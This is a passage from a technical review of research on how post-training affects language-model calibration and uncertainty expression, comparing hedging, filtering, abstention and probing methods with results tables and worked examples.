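With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 0.131. Using the chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 0.027, so post-training accounts for most of the increase in calibration error. In each family, calibration error rose less for the larger model.

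The worst case is Gemma 3 4B. After post-training it got 42% of the questions wrong, and its calibration error was also 0.42, which is what it would have scored if it were 100% confident in every answer it chose.

The test probably had only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because fifteen of the eighteen accuracy figures in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would score an ECE of around 0.05 by chance, so most of these base models may be better calibrated than they look. Chance can't explain a rise from 0.04 to 0.24, but it could easily explain some of the smaller differences between the two prompts.

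### Agreement between repeated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration on questions without lettered options. They drew 50 responses to each question, merged those with the same meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia, obscure facts and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were typically overconfident.

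The theory behind this extends the argument that a miscalibrated base model could still reduce its loss. Suppose that a model's most common answer has a 70% share on certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by a factor $e^{\tau}$, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to one, would correct this. With $\tau = -0.44$ the share falls to 60%, and the average loss falls by

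$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction, at any level of confidence, would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any correction that is easy to learn. To make this correction, the model needs some estimate, before it writes the first word, of how its answers will be distributed. It could plausibly have one when asked to name a capital city, but not when the answer takes a long calculation. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were indeed miscalibrated, though they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

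The same argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the same loss, but not to preference training or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which had also had preference training with DPO.

The fine-tuned version comes from the Zephyr project, whose developers filtered the training dialogues by wording. The test shows no great harm, but the filter targeted boilerplate, and there was no copy trained on the unfiltered dialogues for comparison.

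The test also wouldn't detect a model presenting guesses as facts. It merges responses by meaning, so "maybe it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott" count as the same answer, and a model could stop hedging entirely without changing its score. And the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, so it gives little reason to expect calibration on hard questions that a filter has mostly removed.

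### The dispute over stated confidence

If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, one remedy is to ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that this often worked for commercial models trained on human preferences. They compared the probability a model stated with the agreement among ten sampled answers. These are the calibration errors for GPT-3.5 Turbo when it gave a single best guess.

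| Test | Agreement among samples | Confidence stated with the answer | Confidence stated in a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.131 |
| Science exam questions | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.340 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.431 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three tests, but most of the advantage disappeared when the model answered first and gave its confidence afterwards, and on the science questions stated confidence was then worse calibrated. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped far more than asking for one. On the science questions, the calibration error with four guesses was 0.065 for GPT-3.5 and 0.056 for GPT-4, compared with 0.234 and 0.201 with a single guess.

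Llama 2 70B's stated confidence had less than half the calibration error of its sampled answers on trivia (0.071 against 0.151), but it was a worse guide to which answers to reject.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since post-training worsened the calibration of stated confidence in every model they tested. These are the calibration errors averaged across their six models.

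| How confidence was measured | Base | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Verbal rating | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The two findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence within a post-trained model and didn't measure the stated confidence of its base version. Stated confidence could be the better of the two measures after post-training and still be worse than it was before.

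The last column shows a real conflict, though, because stated percentages are much worse calibrated there than the probabilities of the letters. Some of the conflict probably comes from how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues designed the test. They asked each model about all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong, so a model that claimed full confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Someone using a chatbot normally asks only about the answer it has just given, which is closer to what Tian and colleagues tested.

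Results for OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, suggest that the stage of training also matters. Its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, and *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured each copy's calibration error on trivia questions.

| Copy released after | Token confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.196 | 0.227 |
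| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Token confidence got worse at each stage, while stated confidence got better. A researcher who tested only the first copy would have concluded that asking a model for its confidence is a bad idea, but one who tested only the last would have found it slightly better than reading its token probabilities.

The base version of OLMo 2 was better calibrated than all three copies. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused some of the miscalibration here, although it caused little in the Mistral models. One possible explanation is that Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which makes the measure sensitive to phrasing. For example, suppose each word in "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" is one token. If the model gives the city a probability of 0.7 and each of the other five words a probability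 of 1, the average is 0.95. If the model might phrase the answer in several ways, and gives each of those five words a probability of 0.6 but the city still 0.7, the average is 0.62. Fine-tuning that only standardised the phrasing would therefore look like a large rise in confidence.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues asked for brief answers, which leave less room for differences in phrasing. A measure based on the meanings of sampled answers was also poorly calibrated after supervised fine-tuning (0.258). However, they used a sampling setting that makes likely answers even more likely. This setting turns a 70–30 split between two one-word answers into roughly 84–16, so the samples agree more often than they would if drawn from the model's original probabilities.

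### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, on average by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal ratings. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

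The four options on a multiple-choice question exclude one another, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. When they appeared as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared as their own. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would produce the opposite effect.

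Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence rating. This lowered calibration error, but it may not make the ratings more informative. Because three of the four options were wrong, almost any general reduction in confidence would lower the error. They found that the rise in confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers, and they didn't report AUROC, which would show whether the lower ratings better separate right answers from wrong ones.

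Still, the results show that a post-trained model's stated confidence depends partly on framing. The model may give an answer 90% confidence in one position and 70% in another, even with no new information about it.

### Whether the uncertainty is lost or only unexpressed

A post-trained model may be overconfident because it no longer distinguishes reliable answers from unreliable ones, or because it still does so internally but the distinction has less effect on its output. To look for this distinction, Tan and colleagues gave the post-trained model's answer to the base model and averaged the probabilities the base model assigned to the answer's tokens. They also tried to estimate those probabilities from the post-trained model's internal states.

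Just before choosing a token, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$. Tan and colleagues fitted a linear map,

$$h' = Wh + b,$$

that turns the post-trained model's list into an approximation of the base model's list for the same text. They then ran $h'$ through the last step of the base model, which converts such a list into probabilities. To fit the map they used up to 10,000 questions and the post-trained model's answers, without checking which answers were right.

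The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia. Its last row shows temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the raw scores used to compute the probabilities by a single number. Unlike the other methods, it needs a set of questions with known answers to fit that number.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| Base model reading the same answers | 0.031 | 0.172 |
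| Linear map from the post-trained model's states | 0.039 | 0.185 |
| Post-trained model with temperature scaling | 0.023 | 0.170 |

The map removed more than three quarters of the calibration error without changing the model, so post-training hadn't erased the information. But temperature scaling removed even more, and it has only one adjustable number, while the map has about 17 million. Such a simple correction can't restore a lost distinction between good and bad answers, so much of that distinction must still have been present in the post-trained model's probabilities. On trivia, the main fault was that confidence was uniformly too high.

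The map transfers to new questions better than a fitted temperature does. A temperature fitted to one set of questions raised calibration error by an average of 0.089 on other sets, whereas the map did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar questions. But neither the map nor the base model was well calibrated on every set. On one set of real search queries, the map lowered the error from 0.453 to 0.249, close to the base model's 0.246. Errors that large are a reason not to treat base models as a gold standard.

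The post-trained model may not use this information. The researchers built the map using the base model as a guide, and the post-trained model has no such map. Information can be present in a network's internal states without affecting what it writes. To show that this information affects the model's answers, someone would have to alter the relevant part of $h$ and see whether the model hedged or abstained more.

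The result is even further from showing concealment, which would require the model's own assessment of its doubt to lead it to choose wording that hides the doubt. Training that made hedged openings rare would produce the same unhedged sentences without any such process. The term "hidden guess" means only that a reader can't see that the answer is a guess, whether or not the model intended to hide it.

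A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer from each one. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these provisional answers in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. When both versions chose the same final answer, their provisional answers stayed close from layer to layer, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different final answers, their provisional answers were close in the early layers, then split sharply at a middle layer.

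In the first group, the model seems to retain its uncertainty without expressing it. The second group is harder to interpret because post-training changed the model's answer, and the base model's confidence in the old answer is little guide to how confident the model should be in the new one. Luo and colleagues developed a form of temperature scaling that accounts for both groups and doesn't require known answers. It lowered ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5 14B. These results are for multiple-choice questions, and correcting the probabilities of four answer letters doesn't make a model word its ordinary answers more carefully.

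### Wording that ignores disagreement

The most direct evidence of hidden guessing comes from comparing how firmly a model words an answer with how often it gives the same answer again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, did this for five models from the GPT and Gemini families. For each answer they drew 20 more and took the share that didn't contradict it as the model's confidence, $c$. A judging model rated the wording for decisiveness, $d$, the probability that a reader would give the answer on the strength of the wording alone. The score for the answer is

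$$1 - |d - c|.$$

If 14 of the 20 further answers also name Nouakchott, "It's Nouakchott" has $d = 1$ and $c = 0.7$, so it scores 0.7. A hedge that readers take to mean 70% would score 1.

When given an ordinary request for a short answer, none of the models hedged, and they declined to answer only about 1% of the time. Yet their repeated answers to some questions disagreed considerably, which suggests they were guessing without saying so. The prompt asked for a "succinct" answer of at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging, although the models could still have included a word like "probably".

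When told to hedge if unsure, the models sometimes did, but their hedges matched the actual disagreement only weakly. Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, with 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. The best score, from Gemini Ultra, was 0.70.

That baseline is too low. A model that always speaks with full certainty does score 0.5, but a model that words every answer with the same decisiveness $d$ scores

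$$\tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d),$$

which reaches 0.75 when every answer sounds like a coin toss. Uninformative hedging can therefore beat every result in the study. The score can show that plain wording ignores doubt, but a moderate rise in it doesn't show that hedges have begun to track doubt. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence on that point.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. It also used a better judge, whose ratings of hedges had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 method. These models also largely failed to match their wording to their confidence, and general instructions to express uncertainty helped only slightly. More elaborate prompts, which told the model to reflect on its confidence and put it into words, improved the match by up to 61%. Prompting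 can therefore get models to express at least some of the doubt they leave out, without retraining, although part of the gain may come from hedging more often in general.

Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy can make its wording reflect its consistency less well. The two aims conflict when a model is consistently wrong. If it wrongly names Nouadhibou in all 20 answers and never hedges, its wording matches its consistency, but it is badly calibrated. Repeated sampling can't reveal this kind of error because the answer never changes.

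Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, also report that a model asked the same question repeatedly can give different answers without hedging. They fine-tuned models to restore hedges without changing the distribution of answers. This approach treats the way a model words its answers as separable from the answers themselves.

### Figures for recent models

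Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models between 0.5 and 0.7 on Yona and colleagues' score. Since a model can reach 0.75 by hedging everything equally, a model could score in this range even if its wording carried no information about its confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning models, rating the decisiveness of each step instead of only the final answer. That could show whether doubt in the reasoning trace is missing from the final answer.

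Developers' reports often give no calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine gave results on many tests of ability and safety, but none reported calibration. GPT-4's report had included calibration results three years earlier. The paper describes its review as an illustration and says it may have missed isolated cases.

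To fix this omission on the many benchmarks that already mark answers right or wrong, developers only need to record the model's confidence in each answer. Abstention and error rates are also useful, but they can't replace calibration because they don't distinguish hedged errors from unhedged ones.

### Other causes of overconfidence

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of curation. Developers also change the training objective, the conversation format and often the mix of subjects between the base model and the released one. They rarely publish the samples they discarded, so outsiders can't tell how many were hedged. Comparing training stages narrows the possible causes somewhat. The calibration of OLMo 2's token confidence kept getting worse after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO caused much of the decline in the Mistral models. A filter on the fine-tuning examples can't easily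 explain a decline that appears only in a later stage.

One rival explanation is that rewards favour confident wording or count only right answers. Another is that preference training concentrates probability on the favoured answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "preference collapse" and attribute it to work by Xiao and others. The formula for the best policy under a reward shows how it could happen. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, the first earns 0.1 points more, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the first answer are then multiplied by $e$, and its probability rises to 86%. This happens even if the data contains no hedges and the reward doesn't penalise them.

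The content of the fine-tuning data may matter more than its tone. Tan and colleagues cite research that attributes poor calibration to overlap between fine-tuning examples and what the model learned earlier. Training again on facts the model already knows can raise its confidence without adding knowledge, and the extra confidence may spread to questions it can't answer. Other work they cite attributes the problem to forgetting, in which fine-tuning damages features that supported good calibration.

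The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* proposes a cause that would operate even with perfect data. In pretraining, a model reads text by people who often have information it lacks, and it learns to treat the earlier text as evidence about what comes next. If a physics professor calls a method the best in the field, the rest of the document will probably be consistent with that. Post-training then teaches the model to write like an expert. When it invents a fact, it continues as if an expert had written it, so it seldom goes back to correct the error.

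Models are more confident in answers that appear in the assistant's turn, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. If the account is right, the gap should grow during post-training, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only post-trained models. A reply to the essay also cites OpenAI's o1, which can stop in its reasoning before stating a fact it hasn't established and then work it out, so later training can evidently weaken the habit.

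The essay also points out that to write "I don't know" in the right place, someone writing an example answer needs to know what the model knows as well as what is true. Human-written examples will therefore contain plain, correct answers to questions that the model can't answer, and these teach it to guess without saying so, even if nobody has removed any hedges. Any hedges in such examples reflect the writer's doubt, which may have little to do with the model's. Keeping them would preserve a hedging style, but the model would still have to learn when to use it.

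## Removing what the model does not know, or keeping it and marking the doubt

Curators can test what a model knows before choosing its training examples. These tests provide the strongest case for discarding examples because they do not depend on how an answer is worded. A filter that removes hedged answers may drop one about a fact the model knows well and keep an unhedged answer about a fact it does not know. A filter based on the model's knowledge does the reverse, so it can remove unhedged answers that would teach the model to guess without signaling doubt.

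*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a set of high-quality answers for fine-tuning. One answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. A base model has probably never learned this reference, so training on this answer gives the model practice in producing exact citations it doesn't know.

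### Why unfamiliar facts do harm

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory, varying the share of examples that contained new facts. The models learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with their existing knowledge. As they eventually learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

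*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding by Kang and colleagues that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses it saw for unfamiliar training examples. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the few hard ones that survived the filter all had plain answers. If Kang and colleagues are right, those few would shape the model's behaviour on hard questions far more than their number suggests. Unfamiliar examples that admit doubt could instead lead the model to express doubt when it can't answer.

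A rival explanation is that the errors come from forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tunes a model on a mixture of facts it knows well and facts it doesn't know, then measures damage to old knowledge by the fall in accuracy on other well-known facts left out of the training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports similar damage. Fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly worsened a model's recall of facts about earlier individuals, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly helped.

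The two accounts differ on how much hedges help. If a model copies the wording of its unfamiliar examples, hedged examples should teach it to hedge. If the harm comes from overwriting old facts, a hedge does little to prevent it, because the model still has to learn the new fact that follows "I think". Neither account supports removing the hedge and keeping the unfamiliar fact.

### Selecting what the model already knows

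Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, built a filter called NOVA on this idea. They draw several responses to each instruction from the base model and compute two quantities. One is the spread of the responses, which they calculate from the model's internal representations. The other is the share of responses that mean the same as the reference answer in the dataset. The familiarity score is

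$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{\text{share of responses that match the reference answer}}{\text{spread of the responses}}.$$

If 14 of 20 responses contain the reference answer "Nouakchott", the share is 0.7. If none do, the share is zero and the example falls to the bottom of the familiarity ranking. Si and colleagues average each example's familiarity rank with its quality rank, which comes from a reward model, and keep the top 5% to 15%.

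Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different selections from about 52,000 examples with answers by GPT-4, then had it write biographies and checked the claims in them.

| Training data | True claims in biographies | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5% | 64.6 |

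Selecting on familiarity alone gave the most truthful model, but it followed instructions much less well. Combining the two scores kept a large part of the gain without weakening instruction following. Three other filters that ignore familiarity reached about 47% with the same amount of data, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on it. Accounting for what the model knows therefore added between 3 and 7 percentage points, depending on which quality filter is used for comparison.

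Avoiding unfamiliar training data made the model more accurate but did not teach it to decline to answer. The model trained on the combined selection still responded to every request for a biography, and about half of its claims were false.

Si and colleagues also looked for overconfidence in the 15 worst responses from each model. The average probability per token worked out to about 0.82 for the model trained on all the data and 0.70 for the one trained with NOVA. Lower confidence in bad answers is welcome, but the sample is small and leaves out good answers, on which confidence may have fallen just as much.

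### Cutting doubtful claims or flagging them

Dropping whole examples wastes good answers that contain one obscure detail. Wu and colleagues instead worked claim by claim, and compared removing unfamiliar claims with keeping them and marking them as uncertain. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) groups this kind of removal with replacing the reference answers with the base model's own, and treats both as approximations to training a model only on what it knows.

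To find the unfamiliar claims, Wu and colleagues ran each training answer through the base model and looked at the alternatives it considered at each token. Some alternatives would keep the meaning of the claim and others would contradict it. The uncertainty of a claim is

$$u = 1 - \prod_i \frac{P_i(\text{same meaning})}{P_i(\text{same meaning}) + P_i(\text{contradiction})},$$

where the product runs over the claim's tokens. Suppose the claim is that Paris has 2 million inhabitants. At the number, the model gives 30% to "2", 45% to other numbers and the rest to words that would begin a different kind of statement. The ratio is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, and if nothing else in the claim is in doubt, its uncertainty is 0.6.

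Wu and colleagues labelled the most uncertain quarter of claims in each dataset as unfamiliar. Because this cutoff is relative, they would label a quarter of the claims unfamiliar even for a model that knew nearly everything in the data.

In UNITcut, another language model rewrites each answer using only the familiar claims, or apologises if none are left. UNITref keeps the original answer and adds a "reflection" after it that lists up to ten doubtful claims, so readers can see which parts to check. An answer with more than ten gets a general warning, and one with none gets a statement of confidence.

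The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on LFRQA, a set of human-written answers from seven fields such as finance and biomedicine, with and without LIMA. The models then wrote 500 biographies. A fact-checking system measured the share of true claims. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore truth, judged how informative each answer was compared with one from a baseline model. A score of 50 means the two were equally informative. For UNITref, both scores cover the answer but not the reflection.

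| Model and data | True claims: ordinary / cut / flagged | Informativeness: ordinary / cut / flagged | Accuracy of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2% / 70.5% / 49.8% | 15.6 / 10.0 / 15.8 | 54.2% |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8% / 64.3% / 45.9% | 26.3 / 12.8 / 24.2 | 53.3% |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6% / 54.4% / 44.9% | 47.5 / 39.7 / 36.0 | 55.4% |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6% / 49.9% / 46.9% | 36.3 / 44.7 / 43.4 | 54.4% |

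Cutting what the models did not know made them more truthful in every row, and in all 32 comparisons that Wu and colleagues ran with different amounts of data and a second test on obscure subjects. The gains were much larger for the weaker Llama model, which also became less informative, while Qwen often stayed just as informative. Wu and colleagues did not run a control that removed the same number of claims at random, so shorter training answers or the rewriter's style may account for some of the improvement.

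The last column averages the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Random flagging gives 50%, so the flags were only slightly better than chance. Suppose the Llama model in the first row writes 100 claims, half of them true, and flags a quarter of the true ones. To score 54.2%, it must flag a third of the false ones. A reader who ignored every flagged claim would be left with 71 claims, of which 53% are true. The model trained on cut answers reached 70.5% without readers having to ignore any claims.

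The flags matched the model's own uncertainty fairly well, with an accuracy of 69% in the same row when measured against the uncertainty score instead of the truth. But uncertainty was a weak guide to error here. Even the best possible cutoff on the score would have given an accuracy of about 64% against the truth. In the example, 62% of the claims left for the reader would then be true.

Discarding was clearly better for truthfulness, but the comparison provides much less evidence about calibration. Wu and colleagues reported no calibration error for either version and didn't test whether the model trained on cut answers could identify which of its remaining claims were shaky. If readers take a plain statement to be 90% certain, the gap between how sure that model sounds and how often it is right shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 20, entirely because its accuracy rises. Nearly a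 third of its claims are still false, and they are worded with the same certainty as the true ones.

### Hedges that match the model's agreement with itself

Eikema and colleagues' Faithful Uncertainty Tuning adds hedges to the model's own answers, whereas UNITref attached doubts to answers that people had written. Eikema and colleagues sample ten answers to each question, without any setting that favours the likelier ones. For each answer, they count how many of the other nine don't contradict it. They then add a hedge that matches this level of agreement, chosen from a table based on how people interpret hedges. Finally, they fine-tune the model on all ten of the resulting answers.

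Suppose a model answers "Nouakchott" seven times and "Nouadhibou" three times. Each Nouakchott answer matches six of the other nine (67%) and is marked "likely". Each Nouadhibou answer matches two of the other nine (22%) and is marked "unlikely". The training set then contains seven copies of "It is likely that Nouakchott is the capital" and three of "It is unlikely that Nouadhibou is the capital".

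Nobody checks which city is right, so wrong answers stay in the data, as they did in the experiments that added incorrect samples. But here they appear as often as the model already gives them, so training is unlikely to make them more common.

Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 questions about lesser-known facts. For OLMo 2 13B, training raised Yona and colleagues' score for matching wording to agreement from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the original model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. A model can also score well by hedging every answer equally, but the trained model used the full range of hedges. Assigning the same mix of hedges at random would have scored only about 0.63, so the model's hedges do track agreement.

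The answers themselves barely changed. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, grouped them by meaning and compared the distributions. The two distributions differed about as much as two sets of samples from the original model. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on these questions and from 44.7% to 41.4% on a set of real search queries.

The hedges also seem to have brought the model's tone much closer to its accuracy, although the method isn't designed to do that. If each hedge is counted as the middle of the range it stands for, the answers conveyed about 29% confidence on average, and 22% of them were right. The original model hardly hedged, yet only 24% of its answers were right. These are averages over all answers, so they don't show that each hedge is accurate. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would also learn to call it certain.

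More than half of the trained model's responses described the proposed answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". The statement may be true, but it is an awkward reply to someone who asked who the director was. A curator could choose a friendlier phrase for low agreement, such as "my best guess, which is probably wrong". The choice of hedges seems to matter little for learning, because a different set scored 0.80. The model also tended to sound too doubtful on questions where its samples nearly all agreed. Raters who rewarded humility probably caused the excess hedging in InstructGPT, but here it arose without any raters.

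The model might also learn hedging as a style for one kind of question. The score was still 0.76 on the search queries and 0.77 on trivia, neither of which was in the training data, but all three tests consist of short factual questions with one answer. UNITref had a harder test, since it was trained on expert answers and tested on biographies, and its flags still followed the model's uncertainty. Neither study tested conversation, advice or long reasoning.

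An early experiment suggests that expressions of doubt are easier to use well than expressions of certainty. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) taught GPT-3 with about 50 examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. In one version, the examples included a hedge only when the model had given the right answer a probability below one half. In the other, they included a phrase such as "I'm sure" when the probability was above one half.

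| What GPT-3 learned to add | Accuracy with the phrase | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge when unsure | 74% | 83% |
| A claim of certainty when sure | 80% | 79% |

Hedged answers were wrong more often, whereas claims of certainty did not indicate whether an answer was right. On this evidence, a curator who deletes hedges and keeps emphatic phrases would be removing the more useful of the two. But the model was poor at using either kind of phrase in the right places. It scored 0.56 for hedges and 0.53 for certainty, compared with 0.45 for guessing, and the final test had only 100 questions.

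The position of the phrase mattered more. GPT-3 was right 63% of the time when the phrase came before the answer ("I think it's Paris") and 80% when it came after ("Paris. I think"). Fine-tuning may remove this gap. When Eikema and colleagues tried both positions, accuracy differed by little more than a percentage point.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also replace tentative answers with "I don't know". They usually ask the model every question in a training set, keep the reference answer where the model is right, and put "I don't know" where it is wrong. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines why models trained this way decline too many questions. In earlier work the paper cites, such training cut accuracy on trivia from 45% to 29% because the model declined many questions it could have answered.

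They identify two causes. The first is that similar questions get opposite labels. For example, a model may know that O'Hare airport is in Chicago but wrongly place Chicago Rockford airport there too. The training set then contains "Chicago" for one question and "I don't know" for the other. The model represents the two questions almost identically, so it may learn to decline to answer both.

The second is that the labels go out of date. Fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, even when the examples contain nothing new. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on material it already knew, then checked the exam questions where it had originally given the right answer a probability below one half. That probability rose for 69% of them. Labeling those questions "I don't know" would have trained the model to decline questions it was becoming able to answer.

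Their method, CRaFT, begins with a short practice run of this kind and drops the wrongly answered questions on which the model improves. It then sets the answer to "I don't know" only for the remaining questions on which the model's sampled answers vary most. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after training on trivia questions. The second test uses search queries, which were not in the training set.

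| Model | Trivia: right / wrong / declined | Right among trivia answers | Queries: right / wrong / declined | Right among query answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% / 33% / 0% | 67% | 40% / 60% / 0% | 40% |
| Original, told to decline if it doesn't know | 54% / 21% / 25% | 72% | 31% / 39% / 30% | 45% |
| Usual recipe | 45% / 13% / 41% | 77% | 17% / 26% / 57% | 40% |
| CRaFT | 44% / 11% / 46% | 80% | 19% / 28% / 54% | 41% |

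On trivia, the answers that remain are more reliable, but CRaFT gave up 23 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 22 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least slightly more than giving a right one. Four out of five training examples were "I don't know", which probably contributed to the model's caution.

The benefit disappears on the search queries. The model trained with CRaFT declined more than half of them, and the answers it still gave were no more reliable than the original model's. A simple instruction worked better. Fine-tuning itself may be part of the cause, since a copy trained on ordinary answers also did much worse on these queries. With the older Llama 2 7B, however, the share of given answers that were right rose from 29% to 41%. So learning to decline can carry over to new questions, but not reliably.

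### Learning doubt from easy questions

Matched hedges and abstentions require questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. A strict familiarity filter removes most of these questions, and developers may have few left anyway as models improve. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tested what happens to a confidence estimate when every available question is easy.

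A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether its answer is right. One probe, trained on easy science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly more than 90% of the time, was poorly calibrated on hard ones. The model answered only 25% of a set of graduate-level questions correctly, and the probe's calibration error on them was 0.55. Nearly all the answers in its training data were correct, and it kept predicting that answers would be correct on the harder questions.

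To fix this, the researchers made a copy of the model worse at the easy questions, either by adding random noise to its computations or by partly reversing what it had learned. They trained the probe on the damaged copy, then applied it to the original model, whose answers stayed the same. With added noise, the calibration error fell to 0.18 on the graduate-level questions and from 0.46 to 0.10 on a broader hard exam. The Brier score improved in 11 of the 12 cases they tried.

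Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. The probe got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones in half of the cases. On the graduate-level questions, its Brier score was 0.23, worse than the 0.19 from a constant forecast of 25%, although nobody would know to choose 25% in advance. On easy questions, the noise made the Llama probe underconfident and raised its calibration error from 0.05 to 0.20. Partly reversing the model's learning usually did less damage on these questions.

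The results show that a confidence estimate learned from successes can be far too high on harder questions. A curator who filters by familiarity could keep some of the rejected questions to train the confidence estimate, without training the model to reproduce their answers. Because the method doesn't change the model's own wording, the results don't show what a language model would write after training only on familiar material.

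### One tentative answer, four treatments

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Mauritania, answers "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". It names Nouakchott in 14 of 20 samples, and it is right 70% of the time on questions with this level of agreement. A curator can treat the response in four ways.

| Treatment | What goes into the training data | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | Nothing | Nothing directly; other examples determine how the model answers similar questions |
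| Strip the hedge | "It's Nouakchott." | To name Nouakchott more often, and to sound certain when three samples in ten disagree |
| Replace it with an abstention | "I don't know." | To decline a question it usually gets right, and perhaps similar ones |
| Match the hedge to agreement | "It is likely that Nouakchott is the capital." | To name Nouakchott, and to use "likely" when about two thirds of its other samples agree |

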